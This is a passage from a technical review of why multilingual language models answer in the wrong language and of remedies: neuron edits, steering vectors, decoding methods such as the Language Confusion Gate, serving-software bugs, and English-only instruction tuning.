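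The repair can also go wrong if too many layers are trained. The paper recommends training Qwen's last two layers in its main text but the last three in its appendix. After five passes through the data, consistency on English questions was 98.1 percent with two layers trained and 29.8 percent with three. Average accuracy was 76.8 percent with two and 40.7 percent with three. The training data contained no English, so the model may have learned to avoid English instead of matching the language of the question. Testing English as well as the languages being fixed would catch this problem.

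### Language neurons

Some researchers have looked for the cause in individual neurons. Each neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream at varying strength. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English, with a version further trained in many languages. They used the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. When Llama answered correctly, tokens from the requested language overtook English tokens in the last few layers. When it was about to switch to the wrong language, English tokens stayed ahead.

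The researchers then scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token. High-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. But the score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it could miss earlier neurons that affect the output through later layers.

To test for causation, Nie and colleagues set 100 neurons to zero and measured the share of lines in the right language across 14 languages.

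| How they chose the neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No change to the model | 35.7% |
| Most often among the highest-scoring | 35.8% |
| Highest total score | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in score after multilingual training | 77.8% |

The last method worked best, so these neurons contribute to the problem. As a side effect, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4 to 44.9 percent on a reasoning test (XNLI) and from 98.4 to 98.2 percent on sentiment classification.

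Nie and colleagues call the result comparable to multilingual training for most languages, but their figures don't support this. The multilingual version averaged 98.0 percent. After the neuron edit, only Portuguese, Spanish and Italian exceeded 90 percent, and Korean reached 40 percent. The best method also requires a multilingual version of the same model to find the neurons, and anyone who has that version could use it instead.

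Finding a language's neurons is difficult. An older method, LAPE, counts how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language and selects neurons that are active mainly in a few languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LAPE ignores negative activations and differences in activation strength. Its method compares the full range of activations and selects neurons whose activations in one language, or a small group of languages, are distinct from those in the others.

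The researchers tested the neurons their new method selected in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the neurons' activations with the average from other languages. This made the model worse at predicting text in the target language. On Wikipedia text, the damage per neuron was 4.9 times as large as for the neurons LAPE selected. Replacing the activations of the new method's English neurons had a measurable effect on English, while doing the same to LAPE's English neurons did not.

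Chinese had almost no effective neurons of its own. Most of its language neurons were shared, especially with Japanese, and changing 232 shared neurons made the model worse at both languages. Disabling neurons to keep stray Chinese out of an answer could therefore harm the model's Japanese. These interventions are causal, but they measure how well the model predicts text in a language, not whether it chooses the right language for an answer.

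### Steering with language vectors

Developers can also push a model towards a language while it is running, without disabling neurons. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* with vectors taken from the model's internal states.

They first ran the same sentences through a model in many languages. For each language and layer, they averaged the vectors over all sentences and tokens. This average, $v_l$, reflects both the language and the content of the sentences. Since the content was the same in every language, they removed it by subtracting the average over all languages:

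$$r_l = v_l - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L} v_k$$

When a user writes in one language and requests another, the method adds the difference between the two language vectors to the model's states:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}}}{\lVert r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength. The method applies this at every layer and to every token except the first, and requires no training.

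The table shows the percentage of lines in the requested language before and after steering. The last column gives the share of questions that the model answered both correctly and in the requested language when prompted in languages such as German, Turkish and Chinese.

| Model | English prompts | Prompts in other languages | Correct and in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 → 97.9% | 33.1 → 93.7% | 16.6 → 25.4% |
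| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 → 95.2% | 58.0 → 88.1% | 27.8 → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 → 94.5% | 35.7 → 76.1% | 17.9 → 27.4% |

The gains were greatest when the prompt was not in English. In one example, Llama was asked a question in French about helium balloons and told to answer in German. It answered in French without steering and in German with it. But even after steering, most questions in the last column did not get a correct answer in the requested language.

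Steering had little effect when the question and answer were in the same language. Llama's accuracy on one such test fell from 64.4 to 61.3 percent, and its share of lines in the right language also fell slightly. On a translated version of MMLU, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points. A competing method, LSI, which alters only selected parts of each vector, did more harm. It lowered Llama's accuracy on the first test to 52.8 percent and barely improved the output language when prompts weren't in English. Steering can also affect the quality of the writing. In one case, ReCoVeR corrected the language and facts of an answer but left an ungrammatical French sentence.

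Sterz and colleagues also trained an extended version, ReCoVeR+, on 4,400 examples. With prompts in languages other than English, it raised Llama's share of correct answers in the requested language to 40.6 percent. But Gemma gave fewer such answers with ReCoVeR+ than with the simple version in Basque and Turkish, which were absent from ReCoVeR+'s training data.

With no language request in the prompt, steering with these vectors controlled the output language of Llama and Gemma better than a written request did.

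Steering mattered most in the early and late layers. When Sterz and colleagues omitted steering from one layer of Qwen at a time, the result suffered most without layers 1 and 2. Omitting layers 22 to 27 also did more harm than omitting middle layers. A change in an early layer passes through the rest of the network, so it can influence the output even if the output language is decided much later.

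### Language information in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that the middle layers are independent of language. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, they averaged the vectors for each of 400,000 sentences that existed in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98 percent of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. If the middle layers represented only meaning, the three versions of a sentence should have had similar vectors.

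They also trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the vectors in each layer. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer.

This rules out the strongest claim about the middle layers, at least in this model, because they clearly retain information about language. It is still compatible with the high similarity between languages that Tamo and colleagues measured, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ consistently enough for a classifier to separate them.

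The experiments also don't show where a model chooses its output language. Martins and Dunn analyzed text the model was reading, and a model translating from Spanish into German has to keep track of both languages. A classifier can also detect information that the model doesn't use to choose its next word. In Qian and Scherrer's results for Ukrainian and Russian, for example, features that clearly separated the two languages did not switch the output.

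In a third experiment, Martins and Dunn intervened on the input. They took 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese and put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each one. The added sentence shifted the model's internal vectors towards its own language, most weakly in the first and last layers. This shows that context affects the middle layers. The researchers did not test whether the shift changed the model's output language, which would require an experiment such as activation patching.

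## Why is a word from the wrong language chosen, and can decoding prevent it?

Decoding is the step in which the software picks the next token, based on the scores the model has given to its whole vocabulary. A wrong-language word can get into the answer because the software picked an unlikely token by chance, or because the wrong-language token had the best score. Cautious settings prevent many of the chance picks but do little when the wrong-language token scores best, a problem for which researchers have developed other decoding methods.

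### How the software picks a token

The softmax formula converts the scores, or logits, into probabilities:

$$P(v_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $v_i$, and *T* is the temperature, which the developer sets. A low temperature gives most of the probability to the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

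Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. Developers therefore often have the software sample, meaning that it picks at random but likelier tokens come up more often. A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and the very unlikely ones may together have a real chance of coming up. Nucleus sampling excludes most of them:

1. The software sorts the tokens from likeliest to least likely.
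2. Starting from the top, it keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. This set is the nucleus.
3. It rescales the probabilities in the nucleus so that they add up to 1, then picks a token at random.

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the toy example "the quick brown", with five possible next tokens and *p* set to 0.75. The table shows each token's probability before and after the software cuts the list down to the nucleus.

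| Next token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | In the nucleus | *T* = 1.0 | In the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.418 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.241 |
| cube | −0.10 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.179 |
| 狐狸 (fox) | −0.20 | 0.084 | excluded | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| after | −0.30 | 0.069 | excluded | 0.128 | excluded |

At a temperature of 0.5, "fox" and "dog" have a combined probability of 0.745, just short of the 0.75 threshold. Adding "cube" brings the total to 0.847, which completes the nucleus and excludes the Chinese word. At a temperature of 1.0, the three English words total only 0.731, so the nucleus includes the Chinese word, which has a 16.2 percent chance after rescaling. Lowering *p* to 0.7 at this temperature excludes it again. If *p* stays at 0.75, raising the temperature to 2.0 increases its chance to 20.5 percent.

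The margins are so narrow that small differences in software matter. Marchisio and colleagues note that some programs define the nucleus as the largest set whose total probability does not exceed *p*. Under that rule, the nucleus at a temperature of 1.0 would stop at "cube", so the same settings could not produce a Chinese word.

Real models rarely give a wrong-language token such a high probability, but small risks add up over a long answer. If the chance of a slip were 0.1 percent at every token, about 10 percent of 100-token answers and 63 percent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one.

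### What happens at a confusion point

To see where real switches occur, Marchisio and colleagues had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers contained unwanted English. The researchers found nine confusion points among 1,500 tokens and compared them with all other positions.

| | At confusion points | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens in the nucleus | 3.56 | 1.61 |
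| Average entropy | 1.23 | 0.36 |

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. In the researchers' example, the English word "called" was the third most likely token, but it had a 22.1 percent chance and the software picked it.

The model's uncertainty was no higher overall in the answers with stray English than in the others (average entropy was 0.353, compared with 0.365). It was unusually high only where the model switched to English.

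This is suggestive, but it rests on only nine points from five answers by one model. Part of the difference is also unavoidable, because the software can pick a less likely token, in any language, only where the nucleus contains more than one token. It would be fairer to compare these points with positions where the software picked a less likely Chinese token, which would show whether switching language takes more uncertainty than an ordinary variation in wording.

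Marchisio and colleagues suspect that stray words are related to gaps in training. If a model has rarely seen a Korean or Chinese token, it may not have learned when to score that token highly, so a common English token can score higher. They did not test this.

### Lower temperatures and beam search

The researchers then ran their benchmark on Command R at five temperatures. The word-level pass rates (WPR) cover six languages with non-Latin scripts, and the line-level pass rates (LPR) cover all the benchmark's languages.

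| Temperature | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 80.1% | 96.8% | 64.0% |

(The paper's text gives 83.5 percent for the monolingual WPR at 1.0, but the results for the six languages average 86.5.)

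WPR fell mostly between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and it fell far more for Chinese and Japanese than for Arabic. In the monolingual setting, Japanese WPR fell from 96.9 percent at a temperature of zero to 74.5 percent at 1.0, while Arabic WPR fell only from 97.6 to 95.9 percent. At a temperature of 0.3, changing *p* from 0.75 to 0.1 made little difference, probably because the nucleus was already small.

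A developer who runs a multilingual chatbot at a temperature of 1.0 could therefore remove many stray words by lowering the temperature. But even at a temperature of zero, where chance plays no part, Command R failed the line-level check on almost a third of cross-lingual prompts. In these answers, the model gave the wrong-language tokens the highest scores.

Greedy decoding considers only one token at a time, so it can miss a sentence that starts with a less likely word but is more likely as a whole. Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial answers, called beams. At each step, it extends every beam with possible next tokens, then keeps the results with the highest total probability. With a single beam, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

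Marchisio and colleagues tried up to ten beams, with mixed results:

| Number of beams | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 94.9% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 96.7% | 68.4% |

Beam search reduced stray words but caused more lines in the wrong language. The increase was largest for languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Korean and Arabic, where the cross-lingual LPR fell from 73.9 to 65.6 percent. The researchers don't explain this, but the search may sometimes find an English answer with a higher total probability than any answer in the requested language. More beams also require more computation.

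The researchers conclude that beam search is better than nucleus sampling for cross-lingual LPR, but this is doubtful. Beam search with one beam should be equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero, yet the first scored 74.1 percent and the second 68.1 percent. This unexplained gap is larger than the effect of going from one beam to ten. With ten beams, the score was almost the same as the best sampling result, 68.2 percent.

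### When the wrong token ranks first

In 2025, *Language Confusion Gate* examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B, the model with the highest rates of stray characters in the paper's translation tests. At 56.7 percent of these points, the wrong-language token had the highest probability, so greedy decoding would pick it.

Greedy decoding reduced the share of translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent. An example shows why the gain can be so small. Suppose a wrong-language token has a probability of 60 percent at one position and 30 percent at another. Sampling would produce 0.9 errors on average across the two positions. Greedy decoding would always make the first error and never the second, for a total of one.

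This fits the Command R results, in which monolingual WPR changed by less than one point between temperatures of 0 and 0.5, so greedy decoding had little advantage over low-temperature sampling there too. Lowering the temperature helps mainly when it was high to begin with.

More encouragingly, a token in the right language was among the top three choices at 99.3 percent of Qwen's confusion points, so removing the wrong-language tokens would nearly always let the software pick one in the right language. (The two percentages match 80 and 140 out of 141 points, so the sample may have been fairly small.) However, a token in the right language isn't necessarily the right word, and removing tokens also has to preserve translation quality.

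### Why common languages score too high

*Language Confusion Gate* traces some of the bad scores to the way a model calculates logits. The last layer produces a vector, *h*, and every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $e_i$, known as its output embedding. The logit is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It can also be written in terms of length and direction:

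$$z_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The length of *h* is the same for every token at a given step, so a token can get a high logit because its vector points in a similar direction to *h* or because its vector is long.

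Suppose *h* has a length of 10 and the model is writing Korean. The Korean word points in a better direction, but the Chinese word has a longer vector:

| Candidate | Length | Cosine | Logit | Logit divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean word | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Chinese word | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.46 | 4.20 |

If these were the only candidates, the Chinese word would have a 61 percent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1.0. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector removes the advantage and gives the Korean word a 69 percent chance.

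The researchers looked for this imbalance in five models. They took the 5 percent of tokens with the longest vectors and calculated what share of each group of tokens fell in that 5 percent. If vector length were unrelated to language, every share would be close to 5 percent.

| Model | Other scripts | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14% | 4.61% | 10.74% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.07% | 5.50% | 6.52% |
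| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.34% | 5.95% | 4.38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.40% | 5.04% | 0.94% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.00% | 7.00% | 0.00% |

Scripts such as Arabic, Korean and Thai are underrepresented in every model. Gemma 3 has the smallest imbalance and, of the four models tested on translation, produced by far the fewest stray characters. At one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, dividing by length removed all the wrong-language tokens from the top ten.

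Vector length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that it doesn't account for confusion between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or between two less common languages, which both have short ones. Their own results are also hard to explain by length alone. Qwen3-8B has proportionally more long vectors for Chinese and Japanese than for Latin script, but its translations contained stray Latin letters almost three times as often as Chinese or Japanese characters. GPT-OSS has no Chinese or Japanese tokens among its longest vectors, yet it put such characters in 0.38 percent of its answers to programming problems.

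For these reasons, the researchers use the corrected scores to train a separate filter rather than to pick words directly. The filter avoids changing the model's scores where its ordinary choices are fine.

### Subtracting the wrong language

An earlier remedy, language-contrastive decoding, compares what a model would write under two instructions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) reasoned that asking for English instead of German should make an English word in the translation even more likely, but a translation in German much less likely.

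To translate into German, the method does the following at each step:

1. The model calculates the next token's probabilities with the real prompt, which asks for German.
2. It repeats the calculation with a contrastive prompt, which has the same source text and the same partial translation but asks for English.
3. The software multiplies the second set of probabilities by a weight, λ, and subtracts them from the first.
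4. It uses the results to choose the next token, and adds that token to both prompts.

For a whole translation *Y* of a source text *X*, the method looks for the lowest value of

$$s(Y,X) = \sum_i -\log\Big(p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X, l) - \lambda \sum_{l'} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X, l')\Big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the translation so far, *l* is the requested language and *l′* is each language to suppress. A high adjusted probability gives a low value, because of the minus sign in front of the logarithm.

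For example, suppose "The" has a probability of 0.50 with the German prompt and "Der" has 0.40. With the English prompt, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01. If λ is 0.5, "The" gets a score of 0.05 and "Der" gets 0.395, so the software picks the German word.

The formula should also keep many words that are the same in both languages. If a product name has a probability of 0.90 under both prompts, the formula lowers it to 0.45. All the alternatives together have only 0.10 under the German prompt, so the name still ranks first.

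Sennrich and colleagues first tested the method on two dedicated translation models, M2M-100 and SMaLL-100. They suppressed English and the source language, the most common wrong languages in translation, and set λ to just 0.1. They combined this with a similar method, source-contrastive decoding, which penalizes translations that would be equally likely for an unrelated source sentence. The table shows how many of 57,684 translations were in each wrong language.

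| Method | M2M-100, English | M2M-100, source language | SMaLL-100, English | SMaLL-100, source language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 260 | 55 | 54 | 63 |
| Source-contrastive only | 375 | 47 | 78 | 70 |
| Both methods | 88 | 28 | 16 | 21 |

Compared with ordinary decoding, source-contrastive decoding alone produced more translations in English, while adding the language contrast produced fewer. These errors were rare even with ordinary decoding, but they clustered in a few translation directions. When M2M-100 translated from Asturian, a language of northern Spain, into Zulu, 5.5 percent of its translations were in English with ordinary decoding and 2.7 percent with both contrasts.

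One of the larger quality gains, in translation from Croatian to Serbian, was partly a coincidence. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, but the reference translations were in Cyrillic. Penalizing Croatian, which uses the Latin alphabet, pushed the output towards Cyrillic, which scored better against those references.

The researchers also tried the method on Llama 2 Chat, translating from English into German and French. They started each reply with "Sure, here's the translation:" and used greedy decoding. The model very often answered in English when asked for German, perhaps partly because the reply began in English. Including one worked example in the prompt improved the translations but did not stop the English output. The share of English output generally fell as λ rose, though a high value eventually harmed the translations. The table shows chrF quality scores, averaged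 over two model sizes with and without an example.

| λ | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 60.3 |
| 0.3 | 52.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.5 | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| 0.7 | 52.5 | 60.3 |
| 0.9 | 51.5 | 59.4 |

The best setting was around 0.3 to 0.5, but the gain was less than one point in a small demonstration on old models. The method requires no training and can separate languages that share an alphabet, but the developer has to know the target language and guess which other languages might appear. The model also has to process an extra prompt for each suppressed language, so suppressing even one roughly doubles the computation.

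### The Language Confusion Gate

A cruder solution is to forbid every token in an unwanted script, but many good answers need more than one script. A user might ask in Arabic for a Python program, or in English for an introduction to a Chinese poem. *Language Confusion Gate* proposes a filter that predicts which scripts are appropriate at each position.

The researchers sorted every token in the model's vocabulary into one of four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols (including numbers and punctuation), and everything else. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, 94,666 are in the Latin family and 27,658 are in the Chinese and Japanese family. Some tokens contain only part of a character. The sorting program puts such a token in the Chinese and Japanese family if it could form part of any character in that family.

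The gate is a small neural network with two layers. It reads the model's final vector, *h*, and predicts which families the next token may come from. To train it, the researchers used about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages and left the language model itself unchanged. At each position, they made the training targets as follows:

1. They divided every logit by the length of the token's vector, to remove the advantage of common languages.
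2. They kept only the leading candidates according to these corrected scores.
3. They marked a family as allowed if at least one of its tokens was among those candidates, and as disallowed otherwise.

$$y_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_t \cap F_i \neq \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_t$ is the set of leading candidates at position *t*, and $F_i$ is the set of tokens in family *i*. The gate learns to predict these zeros and ones from *h*. The targets come from the model's own corrected predictions, so the texts need no hand labeling. Training the gate for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, took about 12 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips.

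When the model writes an answer, the gate acts only if a token from a disallowed family could come up under the current sampling settings. The software then masks that family, which means it removes those tokens from the choice. Several rules limit this:

- The software never masks symbols or the "everything else" family, because common languages rarely pick up stray words from less common ones.
- It always allows the family of the previous token, ignoring symbols.
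- It masks nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from a family that the gate allows.

The last rule prevents a mistaken prediction from forcing the model to use a very unlikely word. The rule about the previous token has a drawback. If a Chinese character slips into a Korean sentence, the rule allows Chinese at the next position, so the gate has to catch the first character.

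The gate sharply reduced stray characters in translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The table shows the share of affected translations and the BLEU score before and after adding the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0% | 4.4 → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4% | 8.4 → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1% | 1.0 → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |
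| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1% | 12.1 → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |

BLEU stayed the same or rose, so the tokens that remained after masking were generally good enough. When the gate was trained on scores that weren't corrected for vector length, 6.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's translations still had stray Latin letters, compared with 2.0 percent when the scores were corrected. For Llama, the figures were 5.7 and 2.9 percent. This comparison is better evidence for the length bias than the table of long vectors, because the researchers changed only the correction.

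The gate also worked on models that reason at length before answering. On programming problems written in Arabic and Hebrew, it reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.5 to 0.06 percent. The share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 67.9 to 67.2 percent for Qwen3-8B but rose slightly for GPT-OSS, so the gate had no consistent effect on ability.

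The gate adds little computation because it is small and reads a vector the model has already calculated. It also works with speculative decoding, a common speedup method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. The gate can filter the large model's scores during that check.

### When the gate blocks a legitimate word

The researchers tested whether the gate removed English that belonged in a translation, using Qwen3-8B translations in which human judges had found the English natural. The gate allowed the English tokens at 86.7 percent of the points where the language changed, so it would have blocked roughly one acceptable switch in eight.

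They also counted how many translations contained any Latin letters, on sentences whose reference translations had some.

| Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.9% | 25.6% |

The researchers compare these figures with a rate of 38.4 percent in the reference translations and 23.3 percent in translations by Claude Sonnet 4. They describe the rates with the gate as not much lower than the reference rate, but Qwen3-8B's is about a third lower. That doesn't necessarily mean a third of the legitimate English was lost, because Claude's low rate suggests that a good translator can often use the local script instead. Still, a company whose users expect product names or technical terms in Latin letters should check how the gate affects them.

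The gate also can't distinguish languages in the same family, such as Spanish and English, or Arabic and Thai. It probably won't help when a model answers a Korean prompt entirely in English. The training targets come from the model's own predictions, and a model that gives English a high probability will have English tokens among its top candidates no matter how the researchers correct the scores. Language-contrastive decoding suits that problem better because it starts from the language the user requested.

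### When the serving software is at fault

The software and hardware that run a model can also corrupt its choice of tokens. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers. The Washington Times (2024) reported that some mixed Spanish and English, used Latin terms or contained invented words. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* quotes an answer that included the words "submarine-else que quesieras que dove in-toe".

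OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the faulty responses to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model picks tokens. Each token is represented by a number, and the model was choosing slightly wrong numbers because its inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics processors. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of opening an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again less than eight hours later.

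Anthropic had a similar fault in August 2025 on the servers that run Claude on Google's TPU chips. According to the company's postmortem, a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English prompts. InfoQ (2025) reports that the misconfiguration affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Claude Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.

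Two other bugs overlapped with this one, which made the cause harder to find. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The other was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens and disrupted Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These faults look like language confusion to the user, but they have a different cause and need a fix other than retraining the model. The Thai characters in the English answers are a clue, because ordinary language confusion usually shifts output towards English or another common language. A sudden increase in wrong-language output on one type of hardware would be another clue.

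Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run seems to do little harm. Marchisio and colleagues stored Command R+'s parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which lowered its average cross-lingual LPR across all languages from 91.0 to 90.1 percent. Its monolingual LPR in Indonesian fell from 97 to 91 percent in one test, but over five repeated runs the compressed model averaged 97.8 percent and the original 96.6 percent.

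Anthropic's tests did not detect its bugs. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a stray character may not change a test score. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. An automatic count of unexpected scripts, like the one in *Language Confusion Gate*, could have flagged the Thai and Chinese characters without anyone reading the conversations.

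## How does training cause wrong-language answers, and how can it cure them?

Instruction tuning on English examples can teach a model to answer in English even when the user writes in another language. Adding a modest share of examples in other languages largely prevents this. When developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, the written reasoning can drift into whichever language produces the most correct answers.

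### English-only instruction tuning

Marchisio and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on monolingual prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. These are the average line-level pass rates (LPR):

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
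| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The base models' scores look better than they are because a base model can pass by continuing a Korean prompt with more Korean, even if it never answers the request. Llama also did worst in these six languages. Across all 15 languages in the benchmark, Llama 2's LPR fell from 97.5 to 48.3 percent, but in Spanish it fell only from 98.0 to 95.7 percent.

Meta and Cohere tuned their models differently in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that English data caused the damage. Marchisio and colleagues therefore tuned Command R Base themselves, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and then with preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained one version only on English data. For the other, they added multilingual data, mostly machine-translated, which made up 10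 percent of the data in the first stage and half in the second.

| Training | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| English fine-tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| English fine-tuning and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
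| Multilingual fine-tuning and preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% | 86.9% |

In the monolingual setting, English-only fine-tuning made the model worse, while multilingual fine-tuning almost eliminated wrong-language lines. A likely reason is that when every request and answer is in English, the rules "answer in English" and "answer in the user's language" fit the data equally well. Even a few examples in other languages fit only the second rule.

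The results behind this average vary widely by language. English-only fine-tuning lowered the LPR from 94.9 to 54.1 percent in Arabic and from 94.2 to 66.7 percent in Korean, but raised it from 74.0 to 96.0 percent in Italian. The English examples may have helped in Italian by teaching the model to answer requests instead of continuing them.

The cross-lingual LPR was almost the same with either kind of fine-tuning. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this is because the cross-lingual prompts are all in English. The model mainly has to learn to obey English instructions such as "Reply in French", and both versions had plenty of English instructions to learn from. (Five worked examples in the prompt had worked better still, without any training.)

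Preference tuning improved the cross-lingual LPR but lowered the word-level pass rate (WPR) in every comparison. The researchers hypothesize a cause based on studies of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. In those studies, training made both the better and the worse answers less likely, so the lost probability had to go to other tokens, possibly including rare ones in the wrong language. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because the word-level check in these languages looks for stray English words, and by the same reasoning, tuning on English answers should make common English words less likely.

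Training data that mixes languages can also cause wrong-language answers. In *CC-Tuning*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of improving multilingual models. One of them, SDRRL, adds mixed-language versions of English examples to the training data. The researchers left it out of their tests of generated text because it could make models answer in a different language from the prompt.

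### Adding a penalty for the wrong language

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_t$ is the next token of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and *m* is the number of tokens. Only the probability of the correct token appears in the formula. If the model gives the correct Korean token a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is 0.51, whether the other 0.4 belongs to Korean synonyms or to an English word. Training makes wrong tokens less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it doesn't treat tokens in the wrong language differently from other wrong tokens.

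Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that this lack of a direct penalty allows language confusion to persist. They measured the loss on Korean answers and on mixed-language ones for versions of SmolLM2 and OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. Both losses fell steadily as training went on, meaning the models got better at predicting both kinds of text, and in OLMo 2 the gap between the losses didn't widen. This is weaker evidence for their suspicion than it may seem, because a model can become better at predicting mixed text without becoming more likely to write it.

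The researchers then tried odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta\log\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}$$

$P_w$ is the model's average probability per token for the preferred answer, and $P_l$ is the same for the rejected one. *r* is the preferred answer's odds divided by the rejected answer's odds, and *β* weights the penalty, here by 0.1. If $P_w$ is 0.5 and $P_l$ is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Lowering $P_l$ to 0.1 raises *r* to 9 and reduces the penalty to 0.11. The model can reduce its loss by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred answer more likely.

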